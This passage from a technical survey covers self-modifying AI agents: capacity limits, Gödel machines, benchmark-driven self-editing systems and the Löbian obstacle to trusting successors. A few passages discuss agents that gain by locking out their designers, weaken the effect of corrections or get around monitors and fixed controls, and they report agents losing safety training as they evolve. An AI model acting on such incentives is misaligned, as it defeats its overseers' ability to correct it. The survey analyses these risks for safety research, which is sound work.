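They divide the agent into five parts: its learning algorithm, its hypothesis class (the set of predictors it can choose from), its architecture, the machine it runs on, and the rule that selects and approves rewrites. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a 2026 paper by the same authors, attributes a different list to this work, with memory and the reward interface in place of the architecture and the machine.

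The agent adopts a rewrite if it can prove that the rewrite immediately raises its utility. Suppose its utility is the share of known examples it labels correctly. It has ten points on a line, each labelled "yes" or "no", and its predictors label points "yes" above a cut-off and "no" below it. The best cut-off gets eight points right. The agent can rewrite itself to allow up to ten cut-offs, with the label switching at each one. It then gets all ten right, which raises its utility. But ten cut-offs can reproduce any labelling of ten points, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the agent will label an eleventh correctly. Wang and colleagues call this conflict the utility-learning tension.

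The VC dimension of a hypothesis class measures its capacity. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, it is 1 for predictors with a single cut-off and 10 for predictors with up to ten cut-offs. If the VC dimension is finite, there is a fixed number of examples that is enough, for every source of data, to get within a chosen margin of the best predictor in the class with high probability. If it is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every source.

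The main theorem extends this guarantee to agents that rewrite themselves. It holds if and only if the combined capacity of all the predictors the agent can reach by rewriting stays below a fixed limit. Limiting each class separately is not enough. A class with one predictor has VC dimension 0, but an agent that may pick any such class after seeing the data can still fit anything. The proof therefore places all reachable classes inside a single family of finite VC dimension.

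Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents will cross the boundary, assuming that the agent can always enlarge its class and that its utility includes a bonus for capacity itself. An agent whose utility rewards only fit has no reason to keep enlarging its class once it fits every example, although by then the class may already be too large for its data.

The proposed remedy, the Two-Gate rule, accepts a rewrite only if the new predictor belongs to a family of limited capacity, fixed in advance, and its error rate on separate validation data is lower than the current predictor's by at least 2ε_V + τ. Here ε_V is the largest likely error in measuring either predictor's error rate. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then reduces the true error rate by at least τ. If the true error rate starts at 0.4 and τ is 0.05, at most eight rewrites can pass. The guarantee covers the whole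 family at once, so it doesn't weaken as rewrites accumulate, unlike the guarantee for the ε-optimiser.

Wang and colleagues tested the Two-Gate rule on synthetic data with 150 training examples and 35% of the labels flipped at random. The agent could raise the degree of a polynomial model step by step, up to 30. Over five random seeds, an agent that accepted any larger model as long as the training loss didn't rise ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 under the Two-Gate rule. The capacity limit was 31, and a polynomial of degree 30 in one variable has 31 coefficients, so the limit may never have rejected a model, in which case the validation gate alone produced the difference.

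### What the capacity condition depends on

How well an agent learns depends only on which predictor it outputs for each set of examples. This choice is a function of the history, so it is part of the agent's policy. The capacity condition, however, depends on how the agent is built. For example, an agent whose class allows a million cut-offs, but whose algorithm always picks the same one, fails a strict capacity limit even though it learns exactly as well as an agent with only that cut-off.

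Large neural networks raise the same issue, because they often generalise well despite having far more capacity than the theory allows for their data. Wang and colleagues reply that a self-modifying agent accumulates risk over hundreds of rewrites, and that this tendency to generalise well cannot offset it. Their evidence, the polynomial experiment, is too small to support such a general claim. They also recommend letting the capacity limit grow with the amount of data. An agent that does this forever can keep learning, but it loses the uniform guarantee because its capacity has no overall limit.

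The machine can also limit which policies the agent can carry out. Wang and colleagues show that an agent that moves to a machine with a fixed, finite memory can lose the ability to learn a single cut-off on the whole numbers, even though the VC dimension is only 1. With N memory states, the agent can remember at most N different cut-offs.

### Teachability as a condition for safety

The position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* builds a safety argument on these results. Behavioural tests examine the current policy, but a self-modifying agent can also change the learner that produces its later policies, for example by letting its capacity outgrow the supply of corrections. The paper concludes that a safe agent must also be "teachable", meaning that corrections still lead to general changes after any permitted series of rewrites.

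The conclusion is reasonable, because program S, which works and installs I, would pass any test of its current action. But the capacity theorem supports the argument less than the paper suggests. The theorem is about the danger of too much capacity, while several of the failures the paper describes involve too little. For example, an agent might discard the concepts it needs to understand a correction, or reduce the weight it gives to corrections. An agent that shrinks its class to a single predictor meets the capacity condition but can't learn anything.

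The paper proposes a separate safeguard, a "learnability floor", which rejects rewrites that leave the agent too insensitive to correction. The main argument for it is that an agent may gain by weakening the effect of corrections, just as the realistic agent gains by locking out its designers.

The paper's experiments train a classifier either up to a fixed budget or well beyond it. Accuracy was 91.7% with the budget and 91.5% without. The gap between test and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058, with reported spreads of 0.034 and 0.037. The same set of corrections then improved accuracy on new correction examples by 0.50 percentage points for the first classifier and 0.44 for the second, with spreads of 0.39 and 0.33. The differences are in the predicted direction but are small compared with the spreads. Neither classifier rewrote itself, so the experiment, which the paper calls a toy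 example, is about training for too long.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied working language-model agents, including some based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that safety training could lose some of its effect as an agent accumulated memories, and that agents could introduce security flaws when they created and reused tools.

A learnability floor also needs protection, since an agent that can edit the test that enforces it can remove it. *Agentic Safety* suggests external approval, hardware limits or monitors that the agent can't change. Teachability then depends on these fixed outside controls, and the agent has the same incentive to get around them as it has to resist correction.

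## Accepting a rewrite by proof or by test

The Gödel machine in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) may rewrite any part of its own text, including the rule for approving rewrites, once it has proved that the change is worthwhile. So, unlike a learnability floor, it doesn't rely on a protected test.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber represents the agent as text in a computer's memory. The state s is a string of bits that holds everything in that memory at a given time step, including the clock, the latest input, the latest output and the software p. (The letter p stands for a text here, not for a policy name.) The initial software, p(1), has two parts that run side by side:

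- The problem solver, e(1), deals with the environment. It can be any ordinary learning algorithm, such as Q-learning.
- The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites. It writes each candidate into a part of s called switchprog. This is a program that, once it runs, can overwrite all of p, including the proof searcher.

The utility function u(s, Env) is the expected sum of rewards from now until the end of the machine's life, given its state s and the environment's state Env. Every instruction takes time, so slow code loses reward. A rewrite that only speeds up the software can therefore have positive value, unlike in Everitt and colleagues' model. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers define self-improvement as finding the same action sooner, and adaptation as finding a better one. But they define their "Gödel agents" only by outward behaviour,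 whereas a Gödel machine reasons about its own program text.

It reasons from axioms that its designer writes into p(1):

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes s.
- Reward axioms state which inputs count as rewards and what computations and actions cost.
- Environment axioms state what the designer knows about how inputs depend on outputs, such as how likely "done" is after work and after idling.
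- Initial-state axioms give the contents of s at the first time step, including the text of p(1).
- Utility axioms define u, and standard axioms cover logic, arithmetic and probability.

The proof searcher runs small programs that assemble proofs from these axioms. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "append axiom n" or "apply rule k to two earlier theorems", so no proof can contain an invalid step. Another instruction reads part of the memory and records its contents as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

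The searcher gives each proof-building program a share of the time that shrinks with the program's length. The search's total running time is within a constant factor of the best program's, but the constant can be enormous. If the best program is 100 bits long and each extra bit halves a program's share, the factor is about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will find a rewrite early on that speeds up the search itself.

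### How a program can contain its own description

The initial-state axioms look circular. If p(1) contained a complete quotation of p(1), the quotation would have to contain another quotation, and so on without end. Schmidhuber replies that software can include a program that prints the software. An instruction in English can do the same:

```
Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:
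"Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"
```

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out both lines by using the quoted words twice, once as text to copy and once as text to put in quotation marks. The quotation contains only the first line, so it doesn't nest endlessly.

A Gödel machine can store a template of its software with a gap in it, and a routine that fills the gap with the template. When a proof needs the axiom "bits m to n of s were z at time 1", the routine computes z. The software can therefore produce its description without storing it. Cantor's argument doesn't apply, because the machine describes one finite string, not every possible policy.

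Access to its own program text doesn't let the machine predict everything it will do. There may be no quicker way to determine what its proof searcher will find over the next year than to run the searcher for a year.

### The target theorem

The machine runs switchprog only after proving a target theorem, which has this form for some time t₁ in the near future:

u(s with switchbit = 1, Env) > u(s with switchbit = 0, Env)

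The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1 at time t₁, switchprog takes over, and if it is 0, the present software carries on and keeps searching for other rewrites. Leaving the program as it is therefore still allows a later rewrite, so the value of this choice already includes any better rewrite that the searcher would find later.

Suppose the solver in the work-and-idle world always idles, and the searcher has found a program A that works at every second step, starting now, but contains no searcher of its own. With a discount factor of 0.9, A is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.2. Suppose also that the present searcher, if left running, would install W after k more steps. Waiting is then worth 0.9ᵏ × 8:

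| Steps until the searcher installs W | Value of waiting | Is the target theorem for A true? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 | no |
| 6 | 4.3 | no |
| 7 | 3.8 | yes |
| 20 | 1.0 | yes |

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem generalises this comparison. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine adopts has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because the right-hand side of the target theorem already covers all those alternatives.

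"Globally optimal" is a strong name for this property. In the last row of the table, the machine installs A and gets 4.2, although W would have given it 8. The theorem compares A only with what this searcher would have achieved by waiting.

Consistency is also too weak an assumption, because the theorem needs axioms that are true. The axiom "idling always produces 'done'" contradicts nothing else in the list, but a machine that had it in place of the correct axiom could prove that it should install I.

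Both sides of the target theorem use the present utility function and account for which program will act later, so the machine values rewrites realistically in Everitt and colleagues' sense. Schmidhuber says the machine therefore can't switch to a "bogus" utility function that promises large rewards, unless the switch is better according to the old function. The machine may delete its own proof searcher if the best policy is to repeat one simple action forever. Schmidhuber also allows a version of the theorem with ≥ in place of >, which accepts rewrites that leave expected utility unchanged.

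### Limits and attempts at implementation

Schmidhuber concedes that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited resources must ignore some good rewrites. A machine with limited resources must also ignore good rewrites whose proofs are too long for it. In some environments, the machine can never prove any target theorem. Real hardware makes errors, so a realistic version would have to prove statements about probabilities.

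He considers these limits tolerable because a proof needs to show only which of the two utilities is higher, not their exact values. For example, it may be easy to prove that a subroutine twice as fast is worth the moment it takes to install. He adds that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong, since engineers routinely improve software by trying a change and measuring the result.

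Nobody seems to have built a Gödel machine that improves itself in a realistic setting. In 2006, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* noted that practical implementations did not yet exist and would probably need carefully chosen axioms. Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber then published designs in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), and the project was still under way when Muehlhauser interviewed Steunebrink for *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). A survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lists this work among "early attempts" to bridge ideal models and practice. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) considers a feasible implementation to have been out of reach until agents based on language models arrived, but the best-known of those agents accept rewrites without proof.

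### Measuring instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-editing and replaced the proof with a benchmark. They argue that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a tool for running tests ought to help a coding agent, but it may confuse the agent, depending on how the agent's language model was trained.

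A faster proof searcher wouldn't solve this problem. Hardware axioms cover a language model in principle, because its weights are numbers and its steps are arithmetic. But a proof that the tool helps would have to follow that arithmetic through a huge range of tasks and need further axioms about which tasks will come up.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of Python code around a frozen language model. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

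1. It picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chances and a large number of working children lowers them, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes an improvement, and edits a copy of its code accordingly.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

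A new agent can therefore join the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. The ancestry of the best agent in one run includes two such drops. The Gödel machine can't explore this way, because a rewrite replaces the old program with no guarantee that it can be restored. The archive keeps the parent, so a bad rewrite wastes only the computing time spent on it.

The first agent solved 20% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system's changes to itself included a more precise editing tool and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one. In a version where the original agent made all the edits, progress soon levelled off. A version without the archive also did worse,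 because one poor rewrite made later improvements harder.

The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, whereas the first agent scored about 14% on both. Part of the gap is probably luck, because picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to select an agent that suits those particular tasks.

### Editing the procedure that proposes edits

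The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it selects parents or how it turns benchmark logs into an instruction for the next edit. It can still get better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. An agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers doesn't get better at editing its own code as a result.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent solves the problem, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent initially receives the location of the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and it may change any of the code. Parent selection and testing stay fixed in the main experiments.

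They ran each method five times for 100 rounds on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions that train a simulated robot. These are the median scores on held-out tests:

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to both tasks | 0.59 | 0.35 |
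| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The advantage over the hand-adapted version isn't statistically significant, so the experiment shows that an editable meta agent can replace human adaptation but doesn't show that it does better. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. The first agent scored zero on paper review only because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so that score is misleading.

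To test the meta agents themselves, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from these runs, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader for olympiad mathematics. The score rose by 0.63, compared with 0 for the original meta agent. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.62, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.10, so the useful part was the procedure for making edits. During the earlier runs, the meta agents had written a performance tracker and a memory that stored hypotheses about what had worked.

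Transfer mostly gave an early advantage. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and new ones reached 0.61, which is not a significant difference.

### The language model as interpreter

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* formally describes such systems. At step k, the agent is a pair (M, Cₖ), where M is the frozen language model and Cₖ, the harness, is all the text and code around it. For every task, the pair determines the probability of each possible output.

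The harness acts as the program and M as the interpreter. With M fixed, the map from harnesses to behaviour is an interpretation map ι, and different harnesses can produce the same behaviour, as with ordinary programs. An ordinary programming language has a specification from which we can work out what a program will do, but with a language model, the only practical way to find out what a harness will do is usually to run it.

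The meaning of a harness also depends on the model that reads it. Zhang and colleagues ran the first and the best harness from their SWE-bench experiment with other models:

| Harness | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| First | 23.0% | 19.0% |
| Best | 33.0% | 59.5% |

The same edits added 10 points with one model and about 40 with the other. The model that did worse with the first harness did much better with the best one. Ren and colleagues use a similar pair but also let the model's weights change. Every stored harness may then stand for a new policy, even though its text is unchanged. Theorem 16 doesn't cover this case because it assumes ι stays the same.

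### A guarantee for tested rewrites

An agent that edits itself in response to its failures may fix them and break something that used to work. The harness theory splits the effect of a rewrite into these two parts. Let Z be the agent's failure rate, L the contribution of previously failed tasks to the change in average reward, and D the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks that previously succeeded. Then

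gain in average reward ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time, and a rewrite raises the average reward on the failed tasks by 0.4. Then L is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If D is 0.05, the rewrite gains at least 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.085. If D is 0.2, the lower bound is −0.02, so the formula does not guarantee a gain.

In practice, the system has to estimate all three quantities. The paper's acceptance rule requires the estimate of L to reach a threshold, the estimate of D to stay below another, and the guaranteed gain to remain positive after subtracting the possible measurement errors. With errors of 0.02 in L, 0.05 in D and 0.01 in Z, and thresholds of 0.12 and 0.05, the guarantee shrinks to 0.12 − 0.02 − 0.71 × 0.10 = 0.029. (The paper calls this a Two-Gate rule, but unlike Wang and colleagues' rule of the same name, it limits changes in performance rather than capacity.)

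The main theorem bounds the probability that the system adopts a rewrite whose true gain is smaller than guaranteed. These probabilities add up over a series of rewrites. If each step has a 1% chance of error, there is at least a 90% chance that the total gain after ten steps is no less than the sum of the guaranteed gains.

However, the 1% is a share of all attempts, not of adopted rewrites. If the system adopts only two rewrites in a hundred attempts, the theorem allows half of them to be bad.

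The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- A fixed evaluator assigns rewards between 0 and 1. If these can differ from what users actually want by up to 0.02, we must subtract 0.04 from the guaranteed gain, which leaves nothing of the 0.029.
- The mix of tasks doesn't depend on the agent. This fails if users bring harder problems to a better agent.
- The system tests a rewrite on different tasks from those that prompted it, and collects new reference data after every adoption.

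Estimating an agent's average reward on a single task to within 0.01, with 99% confidence, takes about 26,500 runs by the paper's formula. Good agents are harder to improve reliably, because the remaining gains become small compared with the losses that the rule must allow for. With a failure rate of 10% and a limit of 0.05 on D, the rule can accept no rewrites once the average reward reaches 0.955, even with perfect measurements. A second rule, which subtracts the measured losses instead of the maximum allowed, can still accept rewrites above that level. But for a fixed failure rate, any reliable rule needs at least on the order of 1/g test runs in the worst case, where g is the remaining distance to a perfect score.

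The rule can reject many rewrites that appear to meet its target. In an experiment with data-science problems, three methods produced 288 candidate rewrites, and later measurements suggested that between 26% and 39% of each method's candidates met the target. Only two passed validation, and both met the target in the later measurements. Additional runs confirmed a gain of at least 0.0556 for one rewrite that the rule had rejected. The target was lenient. It required L to be at least 0.05 and D at most 0.5, which by the formula above guarantees a gain only for an agent that fails more than 90% of the time.

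### What a proof or a passed test justifies

A proof covers every case that the axioms allow, however rare. The successor described earlier idles forever if a warning light comes on, which happens with probability 0.001 per trial. A tester who runs 1,000 independent trials has a 37% chance of never seeing the light, and needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. A Gödel machine whose axioms include the light can take it into account without observing it.

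Passing a test justifies a claim about the actual system, even if the claim depends on facts that no one has written down as axioms. If the designer wrongly believes that idling produces "done", a Gödel machine will act on the mistake, while a test will show that idling never earns anything. However, the test result holds only for tasks like those in the sample, and only with a certain probability.

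Proof and test also differ because the target theorem covers everything that will follow from a rewrite, including later rewrites, whereas a benchmark measures only what the new agent does now. The harness theory gives an example of a rewrite that raises the average reward but leaves the agent unable to produce another acceptable rewrite. Given enough data, the theory's rule would adopt such a rewrite, because it compares only the rewards before and after. The Darwin Gödel Machine is partly protected against this because it can return to an earlier agent in its archive.

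To use its advantage here, a Gödel machine must prove something about a successor that will also act on proofs. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle.

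## Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way: Löb's theorem

An agent in the work-and-idle world can easily prove what W will do, because W works at every step. A successor that searches for proofs and acts on them is harder to predict, since the agent would have to find the same proofs first. The agent therefore needs a more general argument, such as "my successor acts only on proofs, and whatever it proves is true". The Löbian obstacle is that a consistent agent cannot prove that whatever its successor proves is true if the successor uses the same axioms.

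Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) describes this obstacle and some ways around it. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They add that the agent should not have to predict its successor's exact actions, because a successor it could predict completely would hardly be smarter. They call this requirement the Vingean principle.

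### An agent with a default action

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a compact version of the problem. The agent, like Orseau and Ring's space-time-embedded agents, treats its future versions as part of the world. It makes one observation, o, and takes one action, a, which may include replacing its own code. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. The agent needs a definition of EU in the language of set theory, but never has to calculate EU's values.

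The agent has three parts:

- A fallback policy, F, gives a default action F(o), which could be to do nothing.
- A suggester, which may be clever but which nobody fully trusts, proposes an action a. It must also supply a proof, in a formal theory T, of the target theorem EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, F(o)).
- A verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes the action a, and otherwise it takes the default action.

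T could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the default in the work-and-idle world is to idle forever, the suggester might propose installing W and supply a proof that 8 ≥ 0.

Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can conclude that this agent's expected utility is at least as high as its default action's, even if the suggester is malicious. The agent either takes the default action or takes an alternative that T proves is no worse.

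### Approving a successor of the same design

Suppose the action a installs a successor of the same kind, with a fallback policy F′ and a verifier for proofs in a theory T′. Let π′(o′) be the action that the successor takes after the next observation, o′, and let EU′ give the expected utilities at that point. Fallenstein and Soares derive the target theorem like this:

1. T proves that EU(o, a) is the average of EU′(o′, π′(o′)) over the possible observations o′. (A further term, left out here, covers the chance that the world breaks the agent before it can act.)
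2. T proves that if the successor always took its default action, the average would be at least EU(o, F(o)).
3. By examining the successor's code, T proves that after every o′, the successor either takes its default action or has a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good.
4. T proves that if T′ proves such an inequality, the inequality is true.
5. It follows that, after every o′, the successor's action is at least as good as its default.
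6. Together with steps 1 and 2, this gives EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, F(o)), so the agent may install the successor.

The first two steps are assumptions about the environment, and step 3 follows from the successor's design. Step 4 needs the soundness schema. If □′φ stands for "T′ proves φ" and ⊢ for "proves", the schema says that for every formula φ,

T ⊢ ∀n: □′φ(n) → φ(n)

Here n is a number, which can encode an observation and an action. The argument is consistent with the Vingean principle because the proof in T does not require determining which action π′(o′) is.

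### What Gödel's and Löb's theorems rule out

The natural choice, T′ = T, in which the successor keeps the agent's own theory, fails because of two theorems. They apply to any theory T that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Let □φ mean "T proves φ", and let ⊥ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ means that T is consistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent theory doesn't prove its own consistency:

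If T ⊬ ⊥, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥

Löb's theorem says that if a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it already proves φ:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that the theory is consistent, so by Löb's theorem a theory that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

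The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that says "if L is provable, then φ":

1. By construction, T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ).
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L → φ. It proves □L too, because it can check its own proof of L. It therefore proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □L → □φ.
3. By assumption, T ⊢ □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this gives T ⊢ □L → φ.
4. The sentence □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
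5. T can check that proof, so T ⊢ □L. By step 3, T ⊢ φ.

A theory that contains the soundness schema for itself proves □φ → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, it proves every φ, including 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent. We can still write down such a theory, since this self-reference is as easy to arrange as the Gödel machine's description of itself. But an agent that used it could prove that idling is as good as working or, in Fallenstein and Soares's example, that its successor's default is the worst of all possible policies.

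If both theories are plain ZFC, the agent is presumably consistent but has no schema, so step 4 of the approval argument fails. The agent can prove that its successor will act only on ZFC proofs. But it can't infer "this action is no worse" from "ZFC proves that this action is no worse", even if the successor is an exact copy of itself.

The obstacle concerns proofs that nobody has found yet. Once the agent has seen a proof of φ, it can use φ like any other theorem. It can also approve a successor such as W, whose behaviour it can derive directly. It therefore doesn't help to demand a separate safety proof for every modification, which is the suggestion of one participant in the discussion *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*. The reply there is that research at MIRI, Fallenstein and Soares's institute, starts from this "obvious" strategy. Their agent already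 follows that rule, and the rule prevents it from installing a copy of itself.

The Löbian obstacle is a different limit from undecidability. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions to prove that no universal certifier can judge whether proposed modifications are improvements. An agent can cope with that limit by rejecting the rewrites it can't assess, as long as it can still assess the ones it needs. The Löbian obstacle is more troublesome because it affects the most ordinary kind of rewrite, which leaves the agent's method of reasoning unchanged.

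Fallenstein and Soares show that the Gödel machine faces the same obstacle, and a second one because its default is to remain a Gödel machine. To adopt a rewrite, it must prove that the rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. But it can't prove that its theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that, if it carries on, its searcher will derive a contradiction and, as a result, happen to install an optimal program. They conclude that it can't prove any action strictly better than the default.

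That conclusion is too strong if waiting reduces the payoff. A machine whose problem solver idles can get 8 by installing W at once. If it idles for one more step, it can get at most 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, whatever its searcher finds, so installing W at once is provably better. This bound doesn't show that installing the program that works at every second step is better than waiting, because that program is worth only 4.2.

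### The button that nobody presses

The schema looks harmless, since it says only that proofs are reliable. Fallenstein and Soares use an example to show what an agent could do with it. The agent wants to press a certain button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button, or it can wait and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. Its default action is to press. The agent reasons as follows:

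1. If I wait, my successor will either press the button or find a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing.
2. If it presses, I have achieved my goal.
3. If it finds such a proof, then the proof's conclusion is true, and some later version of me will press the button.
4. Waiting is therefore as good as pressing, so I may wait.

Every later version is in the same situation and reaches the same conclusion, so none ever presses the button, a problem called the procrastination paradox.

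The informal argument works only if the agent is indifferent to delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing the button at the next step is worth only 0.9 now, so step 4 wouldn't follow. But discounting does not help an agent whose theory contains the schema for itself, because that theory is inconsistent and so also proves false inequalities.

The paradox also arises outside formal logic, whenever an agent has enough trust in a successor that reasons in the same way. Fallenstein and Soares report that it reappears, in almost the same form, in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities.

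An agent that uses plain ZFC can't take step 3, so it presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A remedy has to let the agent trust its successor without bringing the paradox back.

### Chains of theories

The simplest remedy gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. All these theories are consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, a standard assumption about very large infinite sets. But after seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

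Starting with a stronger theory allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many. Even if the first agent has a theory that contains the schemas for all the Tₙ, its successor must use some particular Tₙ, which leaves n more rewrites. Indexing the theories by larger ordinals (numbers that extend counting into the infinite) doesn't remove the limit, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

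The agent also loses some mathematical ability with each rewrite. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, and the tree grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the strategy. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, proves this for hydras of any given height, but not for all hydras. The general statement becomes provable when the soundness schema for Peano arithmetic is added to the axioms, as T₁ adds the schema for T₀. An agent that moved from this stronger theory down to Peano arithmetic could no longer prove the general statement.

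A chain that goes up instead of down would avoid these losses, but the most straightforward version fails. In that version, T₀ contains the schema for T₁, T₁ contains the schema for T₂, and so on forever. All the theories follow one pattern, so T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ therefore has the schema for itself for statements that don't mention the indices, which makes it inconsistent.

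Yudkowsky and Herreshoff block this step by adding a condition to each schema, so that Tₙ may rely on Tₙ₊₁ only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as ZF set theory. T₀ can check this condition for any particular n but can't prove it for all n at once, so it can't shift the indices in general. The drawback is that T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that ZF is inconsistent, so an agent built on T₀ would believe something that mathematicians consider false.

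They also propose a version with a single theory and an unknown number κ. If κ is positive, any statement provable in the theory can be accepted as true once κ is replaced with κ − 1. The theory is consistent for every value of κ, so an agent could justify any finite number of rewrites. However, it is unclear what κ would represent in an actual agent's beliefs.

Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. In this sequence, for every n,

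Tₙ ⊢ ∀k: □ₙ₊₁φ(k) → φ(k)

but only for formulas φ(k) that say "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a program can decide ψ for any given k and ℓ. An example is "at every time ℓ, the AI has not yet destroyed the world", if the world is computable. An agent that uses this sequence can justify rewrites indefinitely. The statement "some later version presses the button" has the wrong form, because it says that a suitable time exists rather than that something holds at all times. The schema therefore doesn't support step 3 of the procrastination argument.

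Fallenstein and Soares show that a discounted version of the target theorem has the right form. It becomes "for all T and T′, what the proposed action earns in the first T steps, plus the most it could earn afterwards, is at least what the default earns in the first T′ steps". Suppose the default is to work forever and the proposal is to idle forever. After three steps, idling has earned nothing and can still earn at most 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Working earns more than that in expectation within 23 steps, so a finite calculation refutes the claim that idling is at least as good. The method requires utilities and discount factors that a program can compute exactly.

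### Limits on proof length

A real successor can search only for proofs up to some length. For any fixed length k, T can prove "if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ is true", because there are only finitely many texts of that length to check. But that proof may have to be much longer than k. An agent could then vouch for a successor with a lower limit on proof length than its own, which leads to another descending chain.

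A related problem arises in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which studies programs that read each other's code before playing a game and checks its results with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The paper traces the cases it leaves open to one problem, whether a theory can show, within a budget of k, that a given false sentence has no proof of length at most k. An agent that could show this would know that a successor with the same budget will never prove that particular falsehood.

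Löb's theorem is an advantage in such games. A proof-based version of FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. When two of these programs meet, their design implies that if it is provable that both cooperate, then both do. By Löb's theorem, a proof that both cooperate therefore exists, so they find it and cooperate. *Math for AI safety* notes that the argument also works for copies that search only for proofs up to a limited length, once the limit is large enough. The cooperation depends on Löb's theorem turning a proof of "if provable, then true" into a proof of the statement itself, which is also why the schema is dangerous for a self-modifying agent.

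### Asking only that a proof will exist

Another approach changes what the agent has to prove. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), a program must decide whether to take chocolate and which successors to accept. A program counts as good if it takes the chocolate and so does every successor in every chain starting from it. The obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts any successor it can prove good. To accept itself, it would have to prove that every provably good program is good. For a program that refuses chocolate, this claim amounts to □⊥ → ⊥, which a consistent theory cannot prove, by Löb's theorem.

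The post then weakens the definition. A program now counts as good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in this new sense. A program that accepts exactly the provably good successors meets the second condition by definition, so it can prove itself good and accept itself. It can't prove that all its descendants will take the chocolate. An observer can conclude that they will, but only by assuming that the theory is sound.

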